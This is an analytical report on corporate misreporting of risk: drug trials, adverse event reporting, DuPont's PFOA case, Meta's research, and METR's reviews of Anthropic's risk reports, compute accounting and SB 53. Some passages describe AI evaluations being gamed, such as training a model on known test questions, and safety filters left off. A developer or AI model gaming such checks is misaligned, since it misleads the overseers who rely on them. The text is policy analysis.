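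Researchers choose a trial's main outcome in advance, such as the score on a particular depression scale. In the 11 trials whose articles contradicted the FDA, the main outcome was not statistically significant, and each article instead highlighted another result that was. Nine of the articles left out the main outcome altogether. If a trial of a useless drug measures ten unrelated outcomes, and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one looks like a success is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

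The FDA could see all this because it knew about the trials before anyone had results. A company had to register with the agency every trial it intended to use in its application, along with a protocol for collecting and analysing the data. It then had to report the results using those methods and hand over the raw data, which the FDA's statisticians analysed themselves. The agency would therefore notice if the company hid a failed trial or switched the outcome it reported. Journal readers did not know which trials existed, so they could not tell when a failed one had gone unpublished.

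Turner and colleagues could not determine whether companies had not submitted articles about the failed trials or journals had rejected them. Editors also prefer positive results, so not every missing trial is evidence that a company concealed it.

Trial registration gives the public part of the FDA's advantage. The US government opened a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but companies were slow to use it. In 2004 a group of editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and registrations rose by 73% in five months of the following year. A 2007 law required companies to register many trials and led to a public database of basic results.

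In a follow-up with the same title, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals had accurately reported all 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 negative ones (47%). For the older drugs, they had accurately reported 11% of negative trials (4 of 37, by the follow-up's recount). The exaggeration of the drugs' effect fell by half, from 0.10 to 0.05.

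Registration probably helped, but lawsuits and bad publicity about antidepressants may also have produced some of the improvement. The sample is also small enough that one company's choices can affect the results. Five of the six trials that never appeared in a journal were of one drug, vilazodone, while journals accurately reported every trial of the two newest drugs.

Companies and universities still break the registration rules, and the government has done little about it. Turner and colleagues noted in the follow-up that more than $5 billion in uncollected fines had built up under the 2007 law. Many journals that require registration in advance still publish trials that researchers registered late or never. More than 300 journals now offer to review a study's plan and decide whether to publish before anyone knows the result, but few major medical journals do.

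Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* covers medicine more generally. It reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked. If 60 out of 100 other studies found this, about 76 out of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions, and their conclusions matched their own results less often.

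Sponsored studies did as well as the others on standard quality checks, and did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received the real treatment. A company can pass these checks and still influence the result, for example by comparing its drug with too low a dose of a competitor's. It may also pay mainly for trials of products it already has good reason to think will work, which would not be misleading. The review compared different studies rather than two accounts of the same study, so it cannot separate these explanations. Its evidence on side effects came from only four papers and was too uncertain to show a difference.

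### Late reports of injuries and deaths

Once a drug is on sale, the FDA relies on reports from patients and doctors to find side effects that the trials missed. Most people send these reports to the manufacturer. The manufacturer then has 15 days to forward any report of a serious and unexpected event to the FDA, whether or not it thinks the drug caused the event.

Andrews (2015), in *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths*, describes a study by Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic of 1.6 million adverse event reports about drugs from 2004 to 2014. Companies sent about 90% on time. Of the 160,000 late reports, almost 40,000 took longer than six months. Companies took more than 90 days to forward almost 6% of the reports that involved a death, compared with 4% of the others.

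According to MDedge's *Drug manufacturers delayed reporting serious unexpected adverse events*, reports of deaths were still more likely to be delayed after the researchers adjusted for the patient's age and sex, who made the report and whether it was on paper. Companies may have spent extra time verifying deaths, although the rules do not allow them to delay reports for that reason.

More than 40,000 of the late reports involved deaths. Roughly three-quarters of those would still have been late if companies had reported deaths as promptly as other events, so slow paperwork probably explains more of the delay than selective concealment does.

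The study could also miss the worst behaviour. It measured delay from the date the company said it received the report, and a company can enter a later date or classify the event as not serious. The FDA has sent companies warning letters about both practices, but the chief editor of the journal that published the study said no company had faced disciplinary action for missing the deadline (The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Drug manufacturers delay reporting serious adverse events*).

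A company that withholds evidence of harm may turn out to have a safe product. GlaxoSmithKline paid $3 billion to settle charges about several drugs, including a charge that it withheld safety data about the diabetes drug Avandia. The FDA restricted Avandia in 2010 after a study linked it to heart attacks and strokes, then lifted the special restrictions in 2013 because it concluded that the drug did not increase the risk.

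Medical device manufacturers have 30 days to report deaths, injuries and malfunctions. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4.4 million reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. Manufacturers sent 71% on time and about 14% late. The other 15% had missing or invalid dates, so nobody can tell whether they were late.

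*Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, a press release from the publisher BMJ Group, says that more than 1.2 million reports missed the deadline. That total includes the 685,094 reports with unusable dates. Only 600,497 reports, less than half of the total, are known to be late.

The press release's own figures also allow a comparison with the drug study.

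| Type of event | Reports | Known to be late | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 13,587 | 1,004 | 7% |
| Injury | 1,552,268 | 198,051 | 13% |
| Malfunction | 2,866,693 | 401,442 | 14% |

Device makers reported late less often when a patient had died, the opposite of what the drug study found. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies generally delay reporting their worst news. But patient deaths are often miscategorised as injuries or malfunctions, according to the device study, so some late reports of deaths may be missing from the death figures.

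Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. BD, which makes infusion pumps and had among the most late reports, told MedTech Dive that after an inspection in March 2020 it went back through two million service records and reported the events it found. If so, many of its late reports came from that review. A manufacturer that never searched its old records would have fewer late reports in this study, even though its safety system would be worse.

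Other delays are harder to excuse. Philips recalled more than 15 million breathing machines in 2021 because foam inside them was breaking down. Journalists at the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette and ProPublica found that the company had received thousands of reports of the problem before it notified the FDA.

The drug study and the device study both checked companies' reports against dates the companies had supplied, because neither had an independent record of the events. They could therefore count only the delays that companies had admitted. Reports that companies never sent do not appear in the data.

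### Firms that report their own violations

Self-reporting can also work well. The EPA reduces or waives fines for firms that find, disclose and correct their own violations of environmental law. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that regulators took a disclosure as a sign that a firm was policing itself and moved their enforcement effort elsewhere. Firms that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance, which suggests they were not just confessing to something minor to keep inspectors away.

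The result may not apply to every firm. In the 2008 working-paper version, Toffel and Short found strong evidence of fewer accidental toxic releases among facilities with clean records, but no such evidence among those with a history of problems. Firms that disclose voluntarily may also have been improving anyway. Many disclosures under the EPA's policy have concerned paperwork, such as a missed report, rather than serious pollution.

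The EPA could tell the two groups apart because it had years of inspection records, which AI regulators do not yet have. If a developer volunteers an embarrassing test result, officials can reasonably give it some credit, but they know little about what else the developer might have found.

### What carries over to AI

A plant's instrument and a satellite both measure the same physical quantity, sulphur dioxide, so a large gap between their readings needs explaining. Developers use tests to estimate the chance that an AI model will help someone build a weapon, which is not a physical quantity. The scores depend on how the testers phrase their requests, how many attempts they allow and what tools they give the model, so two honest teams can get different results. If an outside group finds a model more dangerous than its developer did, that gap alone is much weaker evidence of misreporting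 than a gap between a satellite's reading and a plant's.

Some facts about AI are easier to verify. A developer's logs should record how much computing a training run used, how many times staff ran a test and when they first discussed an incident. Auditors could compare the developer's published account with those logs, although a developer that controls the logs could alter them.

The antidepressant trials suggest a remedy for selective disclosure. Before running its tests, a developer could give the regulator a list of them, along with the scoring method and the result that would count as dangerous. Officials would then notice if the published summary left out one of five tests. California's required safety frameworks are a small step in this direction. A registration rule would need some flexibility, because testers may find dangers that nobody planned to look for. It could let them add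 tests as long as they label them as additions.

The Volkswagen case shows the risk of making the plan too predictable. If a developer knows the exact questions, it can train a model to handle them safely without making the model safer in general. A regulator could agree on the method in advance but keep some of the questions secret, just as the EPA could have made its monitoring days harder to anticipate.

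Outsiders can test AI models that are on sale, much as researchers could test diesel cars on the road. But outsiders normally test these models with safeguards in place, and they have no access to models that a developer uses only internally. The developer can also change a model after the test. US government testers get earlier access, but only if the developer agrees.

Outside testers also need to be independent of the company they check, as economists found when they studied pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. A tester that starts out independent can lose that independence. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 conference paper, found that measured air pollution dropped around the time a Chinese city signed a contract with the firm assigned to run its monitoring stations. One possible explanation is that the firms reported lower readings in return for the contracts.

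The duty to report AI incidents is the closest parallel to the FDA's deadlines. In both California and New York, the deadline depends on when the developer became aware of the incident, and its own records will usually be the main evidence of that date. Regulators could require every report to state the date and check a sample against internal messages. They should also expect some developers to search old logs and find incidents they had missed, as BD did. Penalising late reports of those incidents as heavily as deliberate delays would discourage developers from searching.

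## How AI developers' risk reports have held up under outside review

Researchers could check what power plants and drug companies reported against satellite data or government files. Outsiders can rarely check an AI developer's risk report this way, because the company holds most of the evidence. Some of the best evidence on how these reports hold up comes from Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. METR has compared several of Anthropic's published claims with internal material. In the two most informative cases, it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low but criticised how Anthropic had supported or worded its claims.

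### A survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. An AI that could do researchers' jobs might greatly speed up the creation of more powerful AI, or of weapons. Anthropic's models had reached the top scores on most of its tests for this ability, so the tests could no longer rule it out. The company instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, in which the key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

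METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* reports that five of the 16 employees surveyed did not choose the lowest option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic contacted those five and afterwards said the employees had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Its risk report then stated, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

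In fact, one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR suggested it would be more accurate to say that, after the follow-up, fifteen participants put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer. The error affected one answer in 16, and METR learned of it from Anthropic, which probably would not have mentioned the missing answer if it had wanted to hide it.

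The answer options were a bigger problem because the lowest one covered every probability from 0% to 50%. Anthropic could have reported the same result if all 16 employees had put the chance at 45%. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people give any percentage.

Anthropic also followed up only with the employees whose answers implied a higher risk. This can bias a survey even if nobody applies pressure. Suppose 30 out of 100 employees think a model meets the threshold, 70 think it doesn't, and a tenth of each group ticks the wrong box. The survey then records 34 yes answers, seven of them mistaken. If managers check only those 34 people, they correct the seven mistakes but miss the three people who wrongly ticked no, so the final count is 27 instead of 30. Employees may also be more reluctant to give a worrying answer in conversation than on a form. METR saw only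 summaries of Anthropic's conversations, but found no reason in them to think that the company had put strong pressure on anyone.

METR thought the survey's wording could also lead employees to understate what the model could do, though it classed the problem as minor. The introduction told employees that Anthropic would use the survey to help rule a higher risk level in or out, and the key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

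METR also doubted that employees can accurately judge AI's effect on their work. In a trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. The trial is a reason to distrust such surveys, but because the programmers overrated AI, it is not a reason to think the surveys understate AI's abilities.

METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and would probably have rejected the company's conclusion on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests, and because Opus 4.6 had been on sale for months without public reports that the model had automated an important field of research. Some unpublished material that Anthropic shared, including examples of the model's mistakes, also suggested lower risk. Anthropic had therefore left out evidence that would have helped its case, and this omission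 is hard to explain as an attempt to hide risk.

METR wrote a second version of its review assuming that Anthropic would correct the sentence about the survey. The month before, in a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had similarly said that it expected the company to update the public version to match a revised draft. Outside review can therefore improve what developers publish, as well as help readers judge how far to trust it.

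### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR also criticized the February report for considering only whether AI could fully automate research. Progress could still become much faster if AI ran all the experiments while people chose the overall direction.

Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, did discuss partial automation. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company added to its products. The company also said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

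METR read a private version of the same report, which Brinsa (2026) compares with the public version in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

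The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it was not false. But "not yet by a factor of 2" could describe a factor of 1.3 or 1.97, and the public could not tell which was closer. This is nearer to slanted framing than to a false statement. The size of the factor matters to someone judging an AI rule. If a dangerous ability is four years away at the old rate of progress, it would arrive in about three years at 1.3 times that rate and in about two years at 1.97 times. A rule that takes two and a half years to prepare would be ready in the first case and late in the second.

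Anthropic also had a reason to care whether the figure was above or below 2. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment of Anthropic, explains the company's policy in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Anthropic crosses a threshold when two conditions hold:

- It observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
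- The increase is plausibly due to AI rather than to more computing power or other resources.

Because the policy counts expected progress, a statement about the current speed of research could not settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible, since an early warning is useful only if it comes while the risk is still low.

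### METR's own estimate

METR also estimated the acceleration itself. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on the project for eleven weeks, from August to October. METR interviewed Anthropic's staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

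Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that Anthropic adapted from one by the research group Epoch AI. It combines scores from many tests.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
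| Index, other methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index, with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval accounts for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include. Brinsa adds that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later increase look larger. Possible explanations for the 1.4 figure include that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low and that the company tunes its models to the tests less than other developers do.

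Bot Mutiny reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. If total speed doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the speed to 1.8 times its original level, with the rest coming from other causes, such as hiring. Even METR's estimate for October would then be consistent with Anthropic's statement in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. The private version of the August report is therefore better evidence of slanted wording than METR's later estimate is.

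Some outside experts had expected much less acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The gap is partly because outsiders see only the models that companies release. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's earlier estimate of about 1.7 times rose to about 1.9 when its recent internal models were included.

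### The evidence Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's assessment. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and of the bottlenecks that might slow the research.

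Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, McCandlish argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to move faster. McCandlish also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

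This explanation is plausible. If Anthropic published the methods that had doubled its rate of progress, competitors could copy them, and faster progress across the industry is part of the danger the assessment was meant to measure. But Anthropic also has a commercial reason to keep the methods secret, so readers can't tell from the explanation whether safety or profit came first.

METR reduced the problem by describing every redaction that was important to its conclusions, so readers can see which conclusions depend on hidden evidence. They still have to trust METR's judgement of that evidence. According to METR, much of it had more than one plausible interpretation, so other experts who saw it might have reached a different estimate.

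Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic dropped one planned check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR was going to examine how the company divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable. The result would have helped a cost-benefit review, because computing power that a developer already devotes to safety belongs in the business-as-usual baseline. Without such a check, a reviewer has to take the developer's word for how much of its safety work a new rule would cause.

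### What Anthropic told investors

In early November 2026, Anthropic gave investors a stronger warning than the one in its August risk report. In the filing for its share sale, which Cotra quotes, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra thought, based on METR's assessment, that it already had. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", rather than on what it had observed from current models.

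The public account had therefore changed from "not yet by a factor of 2" to "met" in three months. The models improved over that time, and METR published its assessment five days before the amended filing. The August sentence was about AI's current effect on research, while the amended filing relied on expected progress. A company can honestly give both accounts. But in July Anthropic's policy already counted expected progress, so the August report would have been more useful if it had explained how close the company expected to come.

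Securities law may also have influenced the wording. Investors who lose money can sue a company that sells shares to the public if its filing leaves out an important fact, so the company's lawyers have a reason to include a warning early. California's SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

### Incidents that companies leave out of their filings

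Securities filings are less useful as a record of past incidents. A 2026 study matched 307 AI incidents to 21 listed companies and found that only four of the incidents (1.3%) appeared in the companies' filings. Companies don't have to report every incident to their investors, so the omissions don't necessarily show widespread concealment.

US securities law is generally concerned with material facts, which are those a reasonable investor would be substantially likely to consider important. For an uncertain event, courts consider both its probability and its size. If a company with a yearly profit of $50 billion faces a lawsuit over its chatbot, with a 10% chance of losing $100 million, the expected loss is $10 million, or 0.02% of profit. Accountants often start with a rule of thumb that anything below 5% of profit, here $2.5 billion, is probably immaterial. The Securities and Exchange Commission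 has warned companies not to rely on this rule alone, because a small sum can still matter, for example if it conceals a crime. Even so, most AI incidents at very large companies would probably not be material.

The relevant reporting rate is the share of material incidents that companies disclosed. That rate would be 100% if the four incidents that companies named were the only material ones, but at most 10% if 40 of the 307 were material. Researchers could narrow down which incidents were material by looking for those that led to large fines, lost customers or a sharp fall in the share price when the news came out. An undisclosed incident of that kind would be much better evidence of misreporting than the overall count.

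A company may also have described a risk in general terms without naming the incident that prompted it. If the press had already covered the incident, investors would have learned little new from a filing that named it.

A cost-benefit review counts harm to everyone, so it needs a different measure from the one used in securities filings. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to a thousand people and none of them sues, the harm may be serious but cost the company nothing. A reviewer who used securities filings to estimate the benefits of an AI rule would miss this harm even if every company had obeyed securities law.

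### The complaint against OpenAI

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit AI watchdog, complained that OpenAI had omitted risk assessments that SB 53 required. Outsiders can spot a missing assessment more easily than a slanted summary, because they only need to compare the models a company has released with the documents it has published.

It is harder to show that an omission broke the law. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, SB 53 requires it to summarise the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its own safety framework. A developer accused of leaving one out could argue that the new version was only a minor update, or that its framework did not call for an assessment. Either argument may be correct, and outsiders may need internal records to judge it. The complaint alone does not establish that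 OpenAI broke the law or meant to hide anything.

What a developer must summarise also depends partly on what it chose to assess. If its framework omits a danger or describes the assessments vaguely, the developer may have little to summarise. A reviewer checking whether a published record is complete should therefore read the framework as well as the summaries.

### How developers count training compute

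Developers calculate for themselves whether a model exceeds SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations, so a company with a model near the threshold can gain by choosing a method that gives a lower number. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn that unclear accounting methods could create loopholes in laws with such thresholds, and they propose principles for a common standard.

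A hypothetical model shows how much the method can matter.

| What the developer counts | Running total of operations |
|---|---|
| Main training run | 0.7 × 10^26 |
| Plus later training, including fine-tuning | 0.9 × 10^26 |
| Plus the use of another model to generate training data | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Plus experiments and abandoned runs | 1.6 × 10^26 |

SB 53 counts the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and other material modifications. This puts the model at 0.9 × 10^26 operations, just below the threshold. The law does not expressly mention computing used to generate training data, though this could be essential to the model's abilities. Developers acting in good faith could therefore differ on whether to include it.

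Measurement adds more uncertainty. Outsiders often estimate training compute from the hardware:

operations = chips × operations per second per chip × seconds × share of capacity used

Suppose a developer trains a model for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, on 30,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second. At full capacity the chips would perform about 2.6 × 10^26 operations, but they spend much of their time waiting for data. Using 35% of their capacity would put the model below the threshold, at 0.9 × 10^26 operations, while using 45% would put it above, at 1.2 × 10^26. The developer's logs should contain the correct figure, but an outsider who knows only the number of chips and the training dates cannot tell whether the model is above the threshold.

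If a standard counted everything, a developer might do less safety training to keep a model under the threshold. Casper, Bailey and Schreier therefore want accounting rules that prevent manipulation without discouraging safety work.

Even an accurate compute figure can be a poor guide to risk. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration, so developers can evidently make models more capable in other ways. A company could report its compute honestly, stay below the threshold and still build a model with dangerous abilities. California's yearly review of the law's definitions could correct this, but officials will need figures that developers calculate in the same way.

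### Explanations other than deceit

None of these cases proves that a developer meant to mislead. Both of the errors or slants that METR found in Anthropic's wording made the risk look lower, but if honest errors were equally likely to make it look lower or higher, both would make it look lower a quarter of the time. The unpublished evidence in the February case also supported Anthropic's conclusion.

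Anthropic has also published unfavorable facts about itself. It disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In that risk report, the company also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low".

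Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote that Anthropic had revealed a lot of new information that it did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. He had been sceptical of such reports and changed his mind. But his favourable view assumed that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst of it, and outsiders cannot check this from the report alone. Even a company willing to embarrass itself by admitting to one serious failure may have left out others.

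The pattern of redactions gives some support to Anthropic's explanation that it was protecting trade secrets. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) that the company could have redacted or vetoed their review but had removed nothing. In an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies' redactions did not affect METR's conclusions except where noted, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic made its heaviest redactions in the assessment of how it speeds up research, which is probably the subject most valuable to its competitors.

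Haste is another possible cause. Anthropic's August report was 186 pages long, and the private version contained qualifications that a writer might have cut from the public version for brevity. An internal message in which someone asked for a more reassuring sentence would be evidence of deliberate slanting, while early drafts with the published wording, written before anyone knew the result, would be evidence against it.

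Most of this evidence concerns Anthropic because it gave METR unusually broad access. A developer that lets nobody compare its reports with its internal records will have fewer known errors, even if its reports are worse. Officials who ranked developers' honesty by the number of errors found would penalize Anthropic for giving METR that access.

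## Why a firm may choose not to look for risks

A firm that must disclose the risks it finds can avoid having any to report by not looking for them. An official who takes the lack of evidence to mean that the firm's AI is safe will underestimate the harm a rule would prevent.

### How a duty to disclose can reduce testing

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. Firms must publish whatever they learn if disclosure is mandatory, but can keep bad results to themselves if it is voluntary. They test more under the voluntary rule, because with a bad result they then lose only the price of the test.

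Suppose a test costs 5, good news brings the firm 20, and bad news loses it 100 if it has to publish. If the chance of bad news is p, the firm's expected gain from testing is:

mandatory disclosure: (1 − p) × 20 − p × 100 − 5 = 15 − 120p

voluntary disclosure: (1 − p) × 20 − 5 = 15 − 20p

The firm stops testing when the gain falls to zero. This happens at a 12.5% chance of bad news under mandatory disclosure and at 75% under voluntary disclosure.

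| Chance of bad news | Gain from testing, mandatory disclosure | Gain from testing, voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | 14 |
| 12.5% | 0 | 12.5 |
| 30% | −21 | 9 |
| 75% | −75 | 0 |

A duty to disclose therefore produces the least information about the products that firms worry about most. A firm that thinks there is a 5% chance of bad news will test and publish the results, while one that thinks the chance is 30% will not test.

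The example assumes that the firm loses nothing by staying silent. In Polinsky and Shavell's full model, buyers suspect silent firms of hiding something. A good result is then worth more under voluntary disclosure, because it also clears the firm of suspicion. If it were worth 30 instead of 20, the firm would test as long as the chance of bad news was below 83%.

Polinsky and Shavell concluded that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, and they found no simple way to tell which. Their case for voluntary disclosure depends on firms publishing good results, which helps buyers who would otherwise have avoided a safe product. Voluntary disclosure leads to more testing, but the public doesn't learn of any more dangerous products from the extra tests, because firms hide bad results. The case is therefore weaker for a regulator mainly concerned with finding dangers.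 But in their model, a firm cannot make its product safer after a bad result. In practice, a developer that privately finds a flaw may fix it, so testing can still do some good even when the result is hidden.

Officials can also penalize firms for not testing by delaying approval of untested products. If the delay cost the firm in the example 30, the firm would test under mandatory disclosure as long as the chance of bad news was below 37.5%. But officials would need to know which products were untested.

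### Checking the quality of a required test

One remedy is to require firms to test for risks as well as disclose them. Polinsky and Shavell accept that mandatory disclosure would be best if the government could perfectly control how firms investigate risks, but regulators know too little to do so. The testing rules that Polinsky and Shavell cite are narrow. US bicycle makers had to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers had to test for fire resistance but not for toxic smoke.

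Suppose the firm with a 30% chance of bad news must test, but nobody checks how it does so. It could run a weak test that costs 1 and catches a dangerous product only one time in ten. The firm's chance of having to publish bad news would fall to 3%. If officials treat a pass as if the test were thorough, the firm's expected gain is 0.97 × 20 − 0.03 × 100 − 1 = 15.4, compared with an expected loss of 21 from a thorough test. If officials knew how weak the test was, a pass would lower their estimate of the chance that the product is dangerous only from 30% to about 28%.

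A duty to test therefore solves the problem only if someone can check the quality of the test. A regulator could give a developer's testers a model with a deliberately hidden dangerous skill and count how often they find it. Registering tests in advance, as drug companies do with trials, would reveal missing results but would not help if the developer never planned the test.

Ezell and Bucknall include mandatory experiments among seven policy options for improving the evidence about AI risks. Another option is to move risk assessments outside the company, so that the people who choose the test do not lose money from a bad result. A third option, limiting confidentiality, would reveal more bad news but make firms more reluctant to look for it. A fourth, expanding the legal privileges that can keep internal findings out of court, would make it safer for firms to look for risks but could hide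 what they find.

### DuPont and PFOA

The chemical company DuPont did look for risks, and the EPA accused it of withholding the results. From 1951, DuPont used PFOA, a chemical that stays in the human body for years, in connection with Teflon products at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act requires a company to tell the EPA immediately when it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical poses a substantial risk to health or the environment.

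According to the EPA (2004), DuPont found PFOA in the blood of pregnant workers in 1981, and at least one of them had passed it to her fetus. Previously, the EPA had only animal data on this transfer. Nakayama, the EPA's head of enforcement, described the rest of the case in *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order* (2005). By 1987 DuPont understood that drinking water in homes near the plant contained more PFOA than its own guideline allowed, and it confirmed this in 1988 and 1991. In 1997, under a waste permit, the EPA asked DuPont for the "known toxicological information" about PFOA. DuPont replied within about a month but left out the 1981 blood data.

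The EPA learned of these findings only in March 2001, almost 20 years later, from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained the documents in a class action against DuPont. Polinsky and Shavell's model assumes that the state can, at least sometimes, find out whether a firm has information about risk, but in this case the state depended on a private lawsuit to do so.

DuPont settled in December 2005, agreeing to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. According to the EPA (2005), it was the largest civil administrative penalty the agency had ever obtained. The settlement covered eight alleged violations, seven of them under section 8(e). DuPont admitted no liability, and a spokesperson said the company had interpreted the reporting requirements differently from the EPA (*DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades*, 2005). DuPont was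 also ready to argue that the 1981 data only confirmed animal results it had already submitted.

Nakayama calculated that the maximum penalty for withholding the 1981 data alone was $183.8 million, at $25,000 to $27,500 a day. But a judge might have cut this to $16.6 million by limiting the penalty to the last five years, or to $6.1 million by applying a lower rate.

The EPA had also weakened its case on the drinking water. In 1991 it announced a programme that let companies search their files for unreported studies and settle past violations. Such an offer gives firms a reason to look, but the EPA's terms were unclear. DuPont argued that the agency had waived its right to penalise the company for unreported contamination, and the judge said she had "great difficulty making sense" of one of the documents.

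Section 8(e) covers only information that a company already has. If DuPont had never tested its workers' blood, it would have had no results to report and faced no penalty for withholding them. Another company could conclude from the case that it should report promptly, or that it should not test workers' blood. The case does not show which conclusion companies drew. DuPont later settled another case over failing to report possible health risks for $3.3 million, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

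### Meta's research on harm to users

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has been accused more directly of avoiding looking for risks. Sattizahn (2025), who had worked there as a researcher for more than six years, told a US Senate committee in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* that Meta's lawyers had blocked entire studies because it would be "risky" for the company to know the results. He also said the lawyers had told researchers to collect less incriminating data and not to analyse data in ways that might make the products look harmful.

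Meta denied that its lawyers edited results or could approve or reject research. It also said it had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being on its virtual reality platforms since 2022. Sattizahn replied that he and five other whistleblowers had carried out many of those studies, under restrictions that kept them from measuring actual harm. The rejected proposals and the lawyers' comments on them would be better evidence than the number of studies, which cannot settle the dispute because 180 weak studies may reveal less than one good one.

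*Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of Facebook, Instagram* (2025), a Reuters report published by The Jakarta Post, describes a court filing by lawyers for US school districts. According to the filing, Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020 on "Project Mercury", a study of what happened when people stopped using Facebook and Instagram. People who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The filing alleges that Meta then stopped the work, although staff privately told its head of public policy that the findings were valid. It also alleges that Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

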